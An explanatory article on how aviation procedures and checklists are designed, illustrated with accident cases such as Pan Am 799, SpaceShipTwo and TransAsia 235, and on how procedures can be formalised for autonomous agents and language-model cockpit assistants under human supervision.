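# Aviation procedures and autonomous agents: fixed steps, safety limits and conflicting operator inputs

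## What an aviation procedure is and who carries it out

An aviation procedure is a prescribed set of actions for a task, such as starting an engine or dealing with an electrical fire, together with their order and the conditions under which each applies. Pilots do most of this work, but software has begun to share it. A handful of experimental aircraft now take off, navigate and land under computer control, and other programs search an aircraft's manuals while the crew deals with a fault. Here, "agent" means software that reads the state of the aircraft or the airspace and chooses actions or advice by itself. A person still instructs or supervises the agent, and will eventually ask for something the procedure forbids. Whether the agent should comply depends partly on who wrote the procedure and how closely human crews follow it.

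Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, a study of airline cockpits for NASA, list six things that a procedure must specify unambiguously: what the task is, when the crew does it, who does it, how it is done, the sequence of actions, and the feedback, such as a spoken callout or an indicator. Barshi, Mauro and colleagues (2016), in *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, shortened the list to five items and expanded the last into a way to confirm that the crew has done the procedure properly. One of their examples specifies a time, a person and an action: after finishing the after-start procedure and before beginning to taxi, the captain calls for the Before Taxi checklist.

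In real flying, crews seldom do one task at a time. Barshi and colleagues distinguish a task procedure, such as engine start, from a phase procedure, such as everything a crew does before taxi. A phase procedure puts the steps of several tasks in sequence or interleaves them.

Crews use a checklist to carry out a procedure or to verify that they have done so. How they read it matters as well as what it lists. A pilot may run the list silently, or two pilots may use challenge and response, in which one reads out an item and the other answers with its state. The usual account traces the checklist to the 1935 crash of Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, at Wright Field in Ohio. The aircraft crashed because its pilots had not released the gust locks, which hold the control surfaces still on a parked aircraft. Boeing's managers and engineers responded with a written list of things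 to check before takeoff. US rules now require scheduled airlines to give crews an approved check procedure for each aircraft type, designed so that they don't have to remember which items to check.

Each type also has a handbook, the approved manual that holds its procedures and limits. This is usually the Pilot's Operating Handbook for a light aircraft and the Airplane Flight Manual for a larger one. General knowledge of flying does not replace it. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models (programs trained on large bodies of text) in simulated cockpit emergencies. It measures their responses against the handbook of the particular aircraft and traces some of their errors to general knowledge that did not match the handbook.

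Normal procedures cover the routine flight, from preparing the cockpit to shutting down the engines. Abnormal procedures deal with failures that need attention but leave the crew some time, such as the loss of one of two generators. Emergency procedures deal with immediate danger, such as an engine fire. Handbooks differ on where abnormal ends and emergency begins, and many manufacturers and airlines group both as "non-normal". Non-normal procedures tend to branch more than normal ones. For example, if the first steps have not restored a system, the crew may have to move to a separate procedure for a hard reboot.

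A few emergencies leave no time to look up the checklist first. For these, crews learn memory items, which are actions they take immediately, without reading, such as putting on oxygen masks when the cabin loses pressure. They then open the checklist, confirm those actions and complete the remaining steps.

### Where procedures come from, and how practice drifts

Degani and Wiener explain where procedures come from with their "four P's": philosophy, policies, procedures and practices. An airline's philosophy is its managers' general view of how to run the business and fly the aircraft. Policies follow from that philosophy and are broad rules about matters such as training, the use of automation and the exercise of authority. Procedures apply the policies to particular tasks. Practices are what crews actually do on the flight deck.

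The worked example is an instrument approach, in which radio beams guide the aircraft to the runway. If the airline's philosophy is that automation is just one more tool for the pilot, its policy leaves the use of automatic features to the crew, within reason. Under the procedure, the crew first decides how much automation to use, from flying by hand to letting the autopilot follow the beams, because that choice determines how they must set up the cockpit. They then carry out the individual actions, which include tuning in the radio beam, setting the height at which they must decide whether to land, and selecting an autopilot mode.

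Two airlines can fly the same aircraft by different procedures without either being wrong. At most airlines, only the captain could decide to abandon a takeoff, but one company that gave its pilots unusually wide discretion also let the first officer call for it and carry it out. Sometimes the reason for a procedure has little to do with flying. One airline's marketing department wanted captains at the cockpit door to say goodbye to first-class passengers, so the first officer had to do most of the "secure aircraft" checklist alone, although two pilots would normally work through it together. Manufacturers supply procedures with their aircraft, but according to Barshi and colleagues these usually cover only the engineering demands of the equipment. Airlines adapt them to their own routes and crews and write new ones as equipment changes, including one for replacing the paper in a cockpit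 printer.

Practice then drifts away from what the airline wrote. Degani and Wiener use the Greek letter delta for this gap, which has two components, the size of the deviations and how often crews make them. They do not mean delta as a number. A deviation is any departure from the procedure in force, whether a mistake or a deliberate choice. Some are plainly deliberate, as when a first officer asked about a mandatory taxi procedure and the captain answered, "I just don't do that procedure." Others come from boredom or from the complacency that sets in after years without serious trouble.

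Equipment can also lead crews to ignore procedures. Crews often ignored the rule that a pilot left alone in the cockpit above 25,000 feet must wear an oxygen mask, because the masks were uncomfortable and, in some modern aircraft, hard to put back in their holders. One first officer avoided wearing the mask without breaking the rule by asking air traffic control for permission to level off at 25,000 feet until the captain came back, which used extra fuel.

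Some personal habits leave no gap, or "delta", between procedure and practice. Degani and Wiener use the word "technique" for a pilot's own way of doing a task that stays within the procedure. For example, on an approach to San Francisco with set altitudes at certain points, one crew entered those points into the flight computer and named each one after its altitude, so the map display showed each altitude where it applied.

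Delta depends on more than pilot discipline. A pilot who had used a company's new checklists with 20 to 30 first officers told NASA's safety reporting system that they completed all of them correctly only about 30 to 40 percent of the time. The pilot complained that the company had divided the checks into many segments without asking the people who flew the line. In another case, Barshi and colleagues report that airline pilots made 84 percent fewer observed errors after their procedures were redesigned. Neither figure is strong evidence about procedures in general, since the first is one person's estimate and the second comes from the developers of the redesign method. But they make it plausible that a fair share of deviations starts with the person who wrote the procedure.

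### Two pilots, a controller and the word "operator"

An airliner's crew divides its work between a pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and a pilot monitoring, who watches, calls out deviations and operates the systems. The captain commands the aircraft in either role, and captain and first officer commonly swap roles from one flight to the next. Some duties depend on rank and others on role. Barshi and colleagues describe one policy under which the captain calls for checklists on the ground and the pilot flying calls for them in the air. They also warn against inconsistency, such as having the pilot monitoring read out one checklist and the pilot flying read out another.

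One incident report that Degani and Wiener reprint shows why it matters that a second pilot monitors the one flying. The first officer was flying an approach to San Francisco with the autopilot off and the automatic thrust on. While the captain looked down to change a radio frequency, the first officer selected "open descent", a mode in which the aircraft descends with its engines at idle, and chose a target altitude close to the ground. Company procedures explicitly prohibited a target below 1,500 feet above the ground in that mode, but the equipment accepted the setting. The captain noticed that the aircraft was below its proper path and losing speed, and told the first officer to change the mode.

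Crews receive some of their instructions by radio. An air traffic clearance is a controller's authorisation for a flight to proceed under stated conditions, such as a route, an altitude or a particular approach, and is mainly meant to keep aircraft apart. The controller knows the traffic but can't directly see the aircraft's systems, so learns of a failure on board mostly from the crew. Pilots repeat a clearance back so that the controller can catch a mishearing, and both sides use standard phrases for the same reason. In one report that Degani and Wiener collected, a pilot instead asked for "federal aid to Saint Louis", an old cockpit joke for a clearance to that city. The controller thought the aircraft was being hijacked and called the FBI and the airport police.

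In regulations, "operator" means the company that runs flights, and Barshi and colleagues use it that way. Degani and Wiener use "human operator" to mean the pilot. From here on, an operator is a person who instructs or supervises an agent, whether from a cockpit, a control tower or a remote station. An operator input is a spoken or typed instruction, control movement or switch setting that the operator uses to direct the agent or the aircraft. The company that runs flights is called the airline or the operating company.

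### What software does in aircraft in 2026

A conventional autopilot acts within tight bounds. The crew selects a mode and a target, such as a heading, altitude or programmed route, and the autopilot moves the controls to reach and maintain it. It does not assess whether the target is a good one. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads a laboratory for safety-critical decision systems at Stanford University, says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that today's cockpits have plenty of automation that is narrow in scope, while newer systems aim to handle a broader range of unexpected situations.

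Merlin Pilot, from the Boston company Merlin Labs, is one of these systems, and it can fly the aircraft. One component, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, interprets a controller's spoken instructions, generates the reply, and converts any heading, altitude or speed into a command. Another, the flight control computer, directs the aircraft's path. A CNN reporter rode along on a test over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft. The test pilot kept his hands off the controls during takeoff. When a mock controller gave instructions, the system answered over the radio in a synthetic voice, and the aircraft began to turn after the pilot said "Authorize". At the end of the flight, the system flew the approach to touchdown in a slight crosswind.

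Merlin (2023) reported 18 test flights to six airports and more than 66 flight hours in trials in Alaska, during which pilots gave the system spoken commands. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that a Caravan has been flying in New Zealand since 2024 as part of Merlin's unfinished effort to certify the system.

Military customers want to take autonomous flight further. *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* (Ryan, 2026) reported in November that an $8.9 million order moves a project on the C-130J, a four-engine transport, toward ground testing and flight demonstrations. Merlin also plans a medical evacuation exercise in Morocco early in the US fiscal year 2027. According to AVweb's *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*, the Caravan would fly there with no pilot on board and no continuous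 control from the ground, which would remove the person in the left seat who now authorises a turn.

In July, the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 fighter in flight tests, with a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can step in.

Other systems only advise. Murdock, a portable assistant from the Californian company Beacon AI, uses data from the aircraft's avionics and offers the crew information but does not take control. The company says Murdock logged 20 hours over five flights on three US Air Force tankers in August and September 2026 (Anews, *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft*, 2026).

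Kochenderfer's laboratory has tested its own adviser, which runs on an iPad, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, describes it as a very advanced document search. When a warning light comes on, the assistant scans the checklists and manuals, which a pilot would otherwise leaf through, and returns guidance within seconds. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program looks up relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The model can still "hallucinate", or produce something plausible but false, and the team worked hard to reduce that risk. *LeRAAT* (2025), which describes a simulator prototype from the same laboratory, leaves final authority with the pilots and treats the model's output as supplemental guidance.

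The researchers used a full-motion simulator for failures too dangerous to stage in the air. For the flight tests, 24 pilots, whom FlightGlobal identifies as student test pilots, flew a Learjet 25 business jet through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to measure how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions, and ability to diagnose failures that are hard to interpret. Because each pilot flew both with and without the assistant, the researchers can compare each pilot's results, but people tend to do better on a second attempt, so the order of the flights matters. In January 2026 the team was still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper. None seems to have appeared by November, so it is still unknown whether the assistant helped.

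## Why the steps and their order are fixed

A checklist's steps and their order are fixed in advance, whether a pilot looks it up in a binder or an assistant finds it within seconds. There are several reasons for this, and some matter less when software carries out the steps.

The most basic reason for a fixed order is that some actions physically depend on earlier ones. An autopilot can't follow a radio beam to the runway until the crew has tuned in the beam. Tuning meets a precondition, a state that must hold before an action is allowed or can work. Some missing preconditions are obvious because the next action fails, but others are harder to notice. Before takeoff, a crew calculates the speed at which to raise the nose, assuming a particular setting of the flaps, the panels at the back of the wing that add lift at low speed. If the crew leaves the flaps up, the aircraft still accelerates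 normally and the pilot can still raise the nose at that speed, but the wing may not support a safe climb.

A crew also can't undo some actions, or can't undo them in time. During the takeoff run, one pilot calls out V1, the speed beyond which the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. After that the crew normally continues the takeoff even if an engine fails, so any check that might give them a reason to stay on the ground has to come earlier. Pilots can restart an engine they have shut down, but they don't have time to do so a few hundred feet above the ground.

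Memory and attention fail, especially under stress. Barshi and colleagues summarise a study by Au (2005) in which 16 Boeing 737 pilots worked through the memory items of five abnormal checklists in a tabletop exercise. The pilots made errors in identifying the failure, choosing the checklist and carrying out its steps. The study was small, but recall would probably be harder in a real emergency.

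People who work together need to know what the others will do next, and airline pilots often fly with someone whose experience and skills they don't know. Degani and Wiener describe an industry belief that, with good standardisation, another qualified pilot could take over a seat in mid-flight and the flight would continue smoothly. Sometimes an airline's choice of procedure matters less than having everyone follow the same one. Before takeoff, crews at most airlines set the heading selector to the direction of the runway, while crews at one company set the first heading they expect to fly afterwards. A pilot who expects one setting and finds the other could easily misread it.

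Wiener's *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993) reprints a pilot's account of a captain and first officer who disagreed about how to program a descent. The captain wanted to make the computer start the descent earlier by telling it, falsely, that they would use the anti-ice system. The first officer wanted to give it a target five miles short of the real one. While they lost time to the disagreement and to programming mistakes, the aircraft stayed level. It then crossed the controller's assigned point about 250 to 500 feet above the assigned altitude, and the pilots had not warned the controller.

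A check only shows the state of the aircraft at that moment. To be useful, it has to come after the last action that could change that state, while there is still time to correct a mistake. For the flaps, this leaves a short period just before the takeoff run.

The people who write a procedure also have time that the crew lacks. For an electrical fire, for example, they can work out beforehand which circuits a pilot should switch off, and in what order, to keep the instruments needed for landing. But they can't anticipate every emergency. No procedure covered the total loss of hydraulic power that a DC-10 crew faced before crash-landing at Sioux City in 1989.

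### Which reasons apply to software

The flaps and engines work the same way whether a pilot or an agent operates them, so the same preconditions and irreversible actions constrain both. Predictability matters at least as much with an agent as with a pilot. The monitoring pilot catches errors by comparing what happens with what should happen next. If an agent found its own quicker order for each engine start, this comparison would be much harder, even if every sequence worked.

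Software does not tire, and a conventional program runs a stored list the same way every time, so it has much less need for a fixed order as a memory aid. Language models, however, can still leave out steps or invent them. Human fatigue and forgetfulness also still matter wherever a person has to approve the agent's actions, as the test pilot did by saying "Authorize" in Merlin's Caravan.

Advance analysis loses some of its advantage when an autonomous agent is flying, because a computer can calculate in a second what would take a pilot minutes. But the people who write procedures can also draw on structural tests, flight tests and reports of failures in other aircraft, and an agent that lacks this information can't make up for it by calculating faster.

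An agent can improve on a check at a set point by reading the flap position continuously. It still needs a working sensor and a correct rule for when to raise the alarm. Pan Am Flight 799 had an automatic flap warning, but its trigger rule was wrong for the weather.

### Pan Am 799: the action moved and the check did not

On 26 December 1968 the flight, a Boeing 707 carrying cargo and mail, crashed on takeoff from Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska, killing all three crew members. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the flaps were up. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1969) reconstructs how a properly qualified crew left them up.

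The crew had calculated their takeoff speeds for 14 degrees of flap. Pan Am's checklist mentioned the takeoff flaps only in the taxiing section, and the first officer apparently lowered them when the crew first read that section. The captain then raised them without the first officer noticing. He was apparently following Pan Am's cold-weather procedure, under which crews left the flaps up until they had lined up for takeoff. Otherwise, snow or ice could blow onto the screws that drive the flaps and freeze them in the extended position. When the crew reached the flaps item again during a second reading, the captain explained what he had done, and the first officer replied, "Oh, okay, let's not forget them," but the rest of the checklist didn't mention flaps.

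Each of Pan Am's instructions made sense by itself, but the cold-weather procedure moved setting the flaps from taxiing to lineup, and nobody had moved the check with it. The crew had to remember the flaps without a reminder, at night, at an unfamiliar base. The captain was steering along slippery taxiways while the first officer negotiated with air traffic control. Their clearance would expire at 06:15 because a Northwest Airlines flight was due at the same cruising altitude. If they missed that time, they would have to wait about 45 minutes or accept a lower altitude and burn far more fuel. Controllers had extended the deadline six times, and they cleared the flight for takeoff with 30 seconds left.

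Wiener describes defences against error as a series of filters, each of which may let an error through. After the checklist, the next filter at Elmendorf was a horn that should have sounded when the pilots advanced the thrust levers with the flaps in the wrong position. A switch activated the horn only once the levers had moved through 42 degrees, and in very cold air the engines reached takeoff power before the levers had moved that far. According to Boeing, the horn would work at this setting down to about 33°F. The temperature recorded at Elmendorf two minutes after the crash was 6°F.

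Almost two years earlier, in January 1967, Boeing had advised airlines to move the switch to 25 degrees. The change would have kept the horn working down to about −43°F and cost less than $500. But Boeing's bulletin did not define "cold weather", and a Pan Am engineering supervisor decided that the bulletin did not apply to the airline's aircraft.

The 707 left the ground close to its stalling speed. It also had reduced roll control, because its outboard ailerons lock when the flaps are up. The NTSB concluded that none of the circumstances would have caused the accident alone. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to ensure that airline checklists reminded crews of every critical item immediately before takeoff. The FAA first responded with extra checks for cold weather, and the NTSB had to explain that it meant every takeoff. Degani and Wiener mention two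 more US airliners that crashed after taking off without flaps, at Detroit in 1987 and Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988.

### SpaceShipTwo: a limit on one side only

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic's planned passenger flights to the edge of space. It had a "feather", a section of the tail that rotated upward 60 degrees to slow and steady the vehicle as it reentered the atmosphere. Locks held the feather down until the crew needed it, and separate actuators moved it. On 31 October 2014, during a powered test flight over California, the copilot opened the locks too early. The feather rose without any command and the vehicle broke up. The copilot died and the pilot was seriously hurt.

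The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) explains that the copilot was to unlock the feather at Mach 1.4, or 1.4 times the speed of sound. The locks had to stay closed until the vehicle was well past the speed of sound, because near that speed the forces on the tail could overpower the actuators. But the crew could not wait until the descent to unlock the feather either. If the locks jammed, they needed to find out early enough to cut the flight short and avoid a re-entry with the feather down. A caution message therefore appeared if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, and the crew had to abort if it was still locked at Mach 1.8.

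The pilot of SpaceShipTwo went over the unlocking speed aloud less than two minutes before the accident. After the carrier aircraft released the vehicle, the copilot correctly called out Mach 0.8, and half a second later his hand was on the lock handle. He moved the handle at Mach 0.82, at least 13 seconds too early, and the vehicle began to break up about four seconds later.

He had taken part in 112 simulator runs since August, and nobody reported that he had ever unlocked the feather too early. In flight, though, he had to recall three tasks within seconds. The rocket motor also produced vibration and forces that the simulator did not reproduce, and he had not flown the vehicle under power since April 2013. The NTSB thought he might also have been anxious to avoid an abort.

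The only physical barrier was a notch that held the handle until the pilot moved it sideways. The notch protected against an accidental knock but not against someone moving the handle on purpose. The pilot flying was too busy to cross-check the speed, and the vehicle had no interlock, which would have blocked the handle until the vehicle reached a safe speed. According to KQED, investigators said no safeguard existed to overcome the copilot's error.

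Scaled assumed in its hazard analysis that trained pilots would operate the feather correctly every time. Air & Space Magazine's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error* reports that the developers had worried mostly about a pilot unlocking the feather too late, and had not made sure that pilots understood the danger of unlocking it too early. A pilot who knows mainly that unlocking late ends the flight may think that unlocking early is the cautious choice. The NTSB named the company's failure to protect against a single human error as the probable cause of the crash, and treated the copilot's mistake as one that this failure had made possible.

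An agent that read the Mach number directly would probably not have confused two steps in the sequence, but its designers would still have needed to give it the lower limit as a firm condition. If they had been preoccupied with late unlocking, as Scaled was, they might have given it only the upper limit.

### TransAsia 235: action before diagnosis

In Taiwan a few months later, the crew of TransAsia Flight 235 had more time and a clearer procedure. Their ATR 72-600, a twin-propeller airliner, took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015 with 58 people on board. During the first climb, an automatic system feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow. The system is meant to reduce drag after an engine fails, but the Flight Safety Foundation reports that it activated in error. The left engine was still working, and regulators require airliners of this kind to be able to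 climb on one engine.

The crew had to identify the failure before acting on it. According to the investigators' findings, as reproduced by AeroInside, they skipped this procedure and the pilot flying became confused. He reduced power on the left engine, then shut it down. AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015) puts the shutdown 46 seconds after the right propeller feathered. DW's *pilot error behind Taiwan crash* (2015) quotes him as saying "Wow, pulled back wrong side throttle" shortly before the aircraft hit the Keelung River, killing 43 people.

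Forty-six seconds is short, but enough time to compare the instruments of two engines. The crew has to identify the failed engine first because the next actions look almost the same for either engine, and at low altitude they can't recover if they pick the wrong one. An agent that shut down an engine before establishing which had failed would run the same risk, however quickly it worked.

The barriers on this flight were the procedure and the second pilot, another experienced captain, and neither prevented the shutdown. A mechanical barrier would be harder to design here than for SpaceShipTwo, where a single speed threshold would have kept the feather locked. Pilots sometimes have to shut down an engine that still produces power, for instance because it is on fire, so an interlock would need a reliable diagnosis to block disastrous shutdowns without blocking necessary ones.

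TransAsia could also have prepared its crews better. The autofeather fault had occurred twice before without an accident, and the engine manufacturer had issued instructions for handling it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the airline had not adequately informed its pilots of the problem or given them clear takeoff instructions. As with Boeing's bulletin in 1967, a remedy written by people who had studied the fault did not reach the pilots in time.

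### What makes a sequence good

Such cases would tend to be counted as pilot error in accident statistics. In a study of 93 airliner losses that Degani and Wiener cite, "pilot deviation from basic operational procedures" was the leading crew-related factor, at 33 percent. They think the label may mislead, and that investigators should first ask whether the procedures suited the conditions and agreed with each other, and whether something in their design or teaching led a responsible pilot to deviate. Pan Am's captain, for example, was apparently following a company procedure when he raised the flaps, and this undid the result of another procedure. The label fits the TransAsia crew better, since they had a suitable procedure and did not use it.

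Degani and Wiener say a good procedure takes the crew through a task in an efficient, logical and error-resistant way, and helps them coordinate with the cabin and ground crews. Barshi and colleagues stress the fit between the technology, the people and the environment in which they work. A logical sequence can still lack this fit. In another report that Wiener reprints, a captain on approach to Atlanta followed company procedure by turning a knob to set a heading in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The knob was also a button, and he pressed it slightly without noticing. This switched the autopilot to holding its present heading, and the aircraft drifted off the radio beam towards the approach path of a parallel runway. The pilot who reported it blamed the knob and the crew's failure to keep checking the autopilot's mode. The procedure could also have prevented the problem by placing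 the step at a point where an accidental press did no harm.

Barshi and colleagues warn against procedural "band-aids" that deal with the visible problem and leave its cause in place. In their method, designers systematically analyze the tasks, draft a procedure for each one, and find and remove conflicts. They then combine the results into a procedure for the whole phase of flight and test it. Combining them matters in a case like Pan Am's, where the flap check and the cold-weather procedure look harmless separately, and the conflict appears only when someone lays out everything the crew does between starting the engines and taking off.

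Crews are also more likely to ignore procedures that are illogical or inconsistent. A crew that finds a step pointless may drop it, and pilots who move between aircraft types have trouble when the same task has a different order in each. But some steps that look pointless are essential, and a bare list of actions doesn't show which ones. Degani and Wiener hypothesise that if an airline writes down its philosophy and policies, its managers will find contradictions more easily and its crews will know the logic behind each procedure. A study by Antonsen and colleagues (2008), which Barshi and colleagues include in a bibliography on procedure design, offers some support. An organisation got better compliance by keeping its procedures few and simple and, more importantly in the researchers' view, by involving workers broadly in introducing them. Because it did both, it is hard to say how much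 each contributed.

Even a well-designed fixed order can make people miss mistakes. In pen-and-paper experiments by Barshi and Healy (1993), people proofread sets of multiplication problems as a stand-in for verifying a checklist. They caught significantly fewer mistakes when the problems always came in the same order than when the order varied or the researchers added alerts. Routine probably leads people to respond without really looking. Proofreading multiplication problems is very different from flying, and designers can't vary the order of steps in an engine start. But where a crew is only confirming items that don't depend on each other, a designer could vary the order or break up the routine. The same may be worth trying when a pilot has to approve an agent's actions one after another, since after enough correct actions the pilot may approve the next without checking it.

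## Writing a procedure so that a machine can execute and check it

A numbered checklist does not show which steps can safely be reordered. Pilots learn much of this in training, but software that carries out a procedure, or checks whether someone else did so correctly, needs it stated explicitly.

The procedure for an electrical fire in a Cessna 172S, a light single-engine aircraft, is short, and a mistake in its order can feed the fire. *AeroCopilotBench* takes the procedure from the aircraft's handbook, and nine of the 12 language models it tested never got any version of the task fully right. It includes a reference run, which is one correct way through the task. With related switches grouped, and some lighting and monitoring left out, the reference run has 14 steps:

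1. Switch off the standby battery.
2. Switch off the master switch, which controls the main battery and the alternator.
3. Close the cabin vents.
4. Turn off the cabin heat and cabin air.
5. Use the fire extinguisher.
6. Switch off both avionics buses, the circuits that supply the radios and other electronics.
7. Switch off the eight remaining electrical loads.
8. Check that the fire is out.
9. Open the cabin vents.
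10. Turn on the cabin heat and cabin air.
11. Check the circuit breakers.
12. Switch on the master switch.
13. Arm the standby battery.
14. Switch on both avionics buses.

### State, actions, goals and constraints

A machine-readable procedure starts with the state, meaning the value of everything about the aircraft that matters to the task. In the benchmark's simulated cockpit, a model can read and set controls such as the vents. It can read instruments and warnings but not set them. It cannot read or directly set hidden facts, such as whether an engine is on fire, but its actions can affect them.

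The simulator stores each action's preconditions and effects as transition rules. When the model changes a control, the simulator checks whether the conditions of any rule now hold. If they do, it updates the hidden facts and the instruments. For example, one rule clears the electrical fire warning only if the standby battery is off.

Sometimes the software needs a record of past actions as well as the current state. After a low-voltage warning in the 172S, the pilot tries to bring the alternator back but must not try again if the warning returns. The switches can be in the same positions before the first and second attempts, so the software needs a record of the first to detect that another would break the rule.

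A branch makes some steps depend on a condition. The handbook has the pilot restore electrical power only if the fire is out and the flight needs power to reach a suitable place to land. The flight-training website Boldmethod notes that in good visibility the pilot may do better to leave the power off, because switching equipment back on might restart the fire. The procedure can therefore be completed correctly with or without steps 11 to 14, depending on the situation.

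The remaining parts define success. Goals describe the final state, while safety constraints apply to the whole run. A procedure needs both. For example, the vents should be open at the end, so if an agent opened them while the fire was burning and the fire later went out anyway, a check of only the final state would miss the error.

*AeroCopilotBench* writes a task as a list of six parts:

Q = (s₀, u, T, G, P, C)

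Here s₀ is the starting state, u is the instruction to the model, T is the set of transition rules, G is the set of goals and C is the set of safety constraints. P is the subset of G containing the critical goals, which must all be met for the procedure to achieve its main purpose. Each goal is a yes-or-no test of the final state. Each safety constraint is a yes-or-no test of the complete run, so a later correction can't cancel an earlier breach. A run succeeds only if it passes every test in G and C. The model is not given G, P or C.

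### Functional order and safety order

The benchmark stores ordering constraints in two places, depending on what happens if someone acts too early. If an early action has no effect, the order is functional, and the designer puts it in the transition rules, T, because it describes how the aircraft works. For instance, a transition rule might prevent the engine from responding until the fuel pump has been on.

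When steps are ordered for safety, an action taken too early still works but is dangerous. The vents open as easily during a fire as after it, and SpaceShipTwo's lock handle moved as easily at Mach 0.82 as it would have at Mach 1.4. The designer puts this kind of order into the safety constraints, C.

Putting the vent rule into T would give the agent a protection that the real aircraft lacks. If the agent tried to open the simulated vents during a fire, they would stay closed, and the agent would appear to have done no harm. In *AeroCopilotBench*, the vents open and the program records the breach without notifying the model. An agent can often detect a functional mistake because nothing happens, but it may get no such signal after a safety mistake.

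### "Until the fire is out"

In English, the vent rule is "do not open the vents until the fire is out." Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, makes the rule exact enough for a program to check. Its usual "until" operator joins two statements, p and q, and is written "p U q". This is true of a run if q holds at some point and p holds at every point before it.

This is too strong for the vents. Suppose the standby battery stays on, the fire keeps burning, and the crew land with the vents still closed. They have obeyed the rule, but "not opening U fire out" is false, because the fire never went out. The rule needs "weak until", written W:

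p W q = (p U q) or (p holds throughout the run)

The vent rule is then:

(not opening the vents) W (fire out)

When the two requirements are separate, the crew who kept the vents closed comply with the safety requirement. They still failed to put out the fire, but that counts as an unmet goal, so an evaluator can record the run as safe but incomplete.

Weak until has a gap of its own. Once the fire has gone out, the formula places no further limit on the vents, even if the fire starts again when power returns. A rule that covers a second fire has to apply at every moment:

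always (if there is a fire, do not open the vents)

Many of the benchmark's constraints likewise ban a setting while some condition holds. The rule "Always, if there is a fire, the vents are closed" looks almost the same, but a crew would break it the instant a fire started with the vents open, before anyone could reach them. Closing the vents needs to be written as a separate duty with its own deadline.

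### How many orders remain

The handbook numbers its steps, so a pilot who follows it literally can do them in only one order. To see how much of that order depends on the fire check alone, suppose the only requirement is that seven specific steps come before the check and six others come after it. This is an assumption for illustration, not Cessna's rule.

Fourteen steps can be arranged in 14! orders, or about 87 billion. The seven steps before the check can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 orders and the six after it in 6! = 720. This one condition therefore leaves 5,040 × 720 = 3,628,800 acceptable orders, or 1 in 24,024 of the total, whereas the handbook specifies a single order.

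More constraints reduce the number further. If the crew must check the circuit breakers before any of the three steps that restore power, only a quarter of the possible orders, or 907,200, remain.

Some of the orders that satisfy every constraint above are better than others. A pilot could switch off eight minor loads before touching the master switch, for example, and the fire would burn longer than necessary. Preconditions and ordering constraints don't capture this urgency unless someone adds a time limit.

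The looser version is therefore more useful for judging a run than for directing one. An evaluator who accepted only the numbered order would fail a pilot who closed the vents just before switching off the master switch, as well as one who opened them in a fire. *AeroCopilotBench* accepts any order that reaches the goals and breaks no safety constraint. An agent in a real cockpit can still follow the handbook's sequence by default.

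### NASA's procedure languages

NASA's experience shows how much work it takes to make procedures executable by a machine. *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, describes how NASA staff wrote Space Shuttle procedures in Microsoft Word and printed them as books. Space station crews read theirs on a screen from structured files, but the structure covered only layout, such as fonts and indentation. A computer could display a procedure but had no information about its purpose or when it applied.

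The three researchers combined the station's format with PLEXIL, a NASA language for plans that a computer executes, to make the Procedure Representation Language, or PRL. In *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures*, they give it five kinds of condition, which an author can attach to a whole procedure, a step or a single instruction:

| Condition | When the software evaluates it | What happens if it is false |
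|---|---|---|
| Start condition | Before starting | The software waits |
| Precondition | Once the start condition holds | The software exits and reports failure |
| Invariant condition | Throughout the run | The procedure fails |
| End condition | Continuously | The software keeps going |
| Postcondition | After finishing | The procedure has failed |

If "the fire is out" were a start condition for opening the vents, the software would wait until it was true, possibly forever, since weak until doesn't require the condition ever to become true. If it were a precondition and the fire was still burning, the software would abandon the procedure and leave the crew without the remaining steps.

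PRL also lets an author mark a block of instructions as ordered or unordered, but the author has to know which applies. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues explain that the station's procedures did not record this. Some steps had to follow a sequence because of the equipment, such as closing an isolation valve before opening a flow valve, while others were put in order only to make the procedure easier to learn. Crews learned the difference in training. When the researchers encoded two procedures for the station's power system, they found that the text also often omitted the conditions for an action, so software could not have relied on the document alone.

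### Dividing the steps between people and software

A PRL procedure also specifies whether a person, the software, or either may carry out each instruction. Some instructions have to stay manual because no sensor can confirm the result, and others because a flight rule requires human judgment. Where either may act, the operator chooses before the run whether to do the step by hand, let the software do it, or have the software ask for consent first. If the operator refuses consent, the software stops the procedure.

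Schreckenghost and colleagues tried this on a simulated fault in the station's power supply. The software ran a 16-step procedure with every step manual and then with eight steps automated, without any change to the procedure. The researchers wanted to avoid recertifying a procedure each time NASA automated another step.

PRL became the basis of PRIDE, software for writing and running procedures. Engineers who do not program can build a procedure in it by dragging instructions into place. *Procedure Automation* (Schreckenghost, Bell and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with two labels, manual-only and automatable. The researchers had not needed an "automated only" label in any setting where they had used PRIDE.

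When software executes a procedure in PRIDE, it follows the written order and pauses at each manual-only instruction until a person has dealt with it. A person working by hand can change the order, and PRIDE can warn about this but does not prevent it. An author can also require a witness to approve an automated action before the next one begins. Operators can take over automatable steps, for instance to check that a sensor's readings make sense after replacing it.

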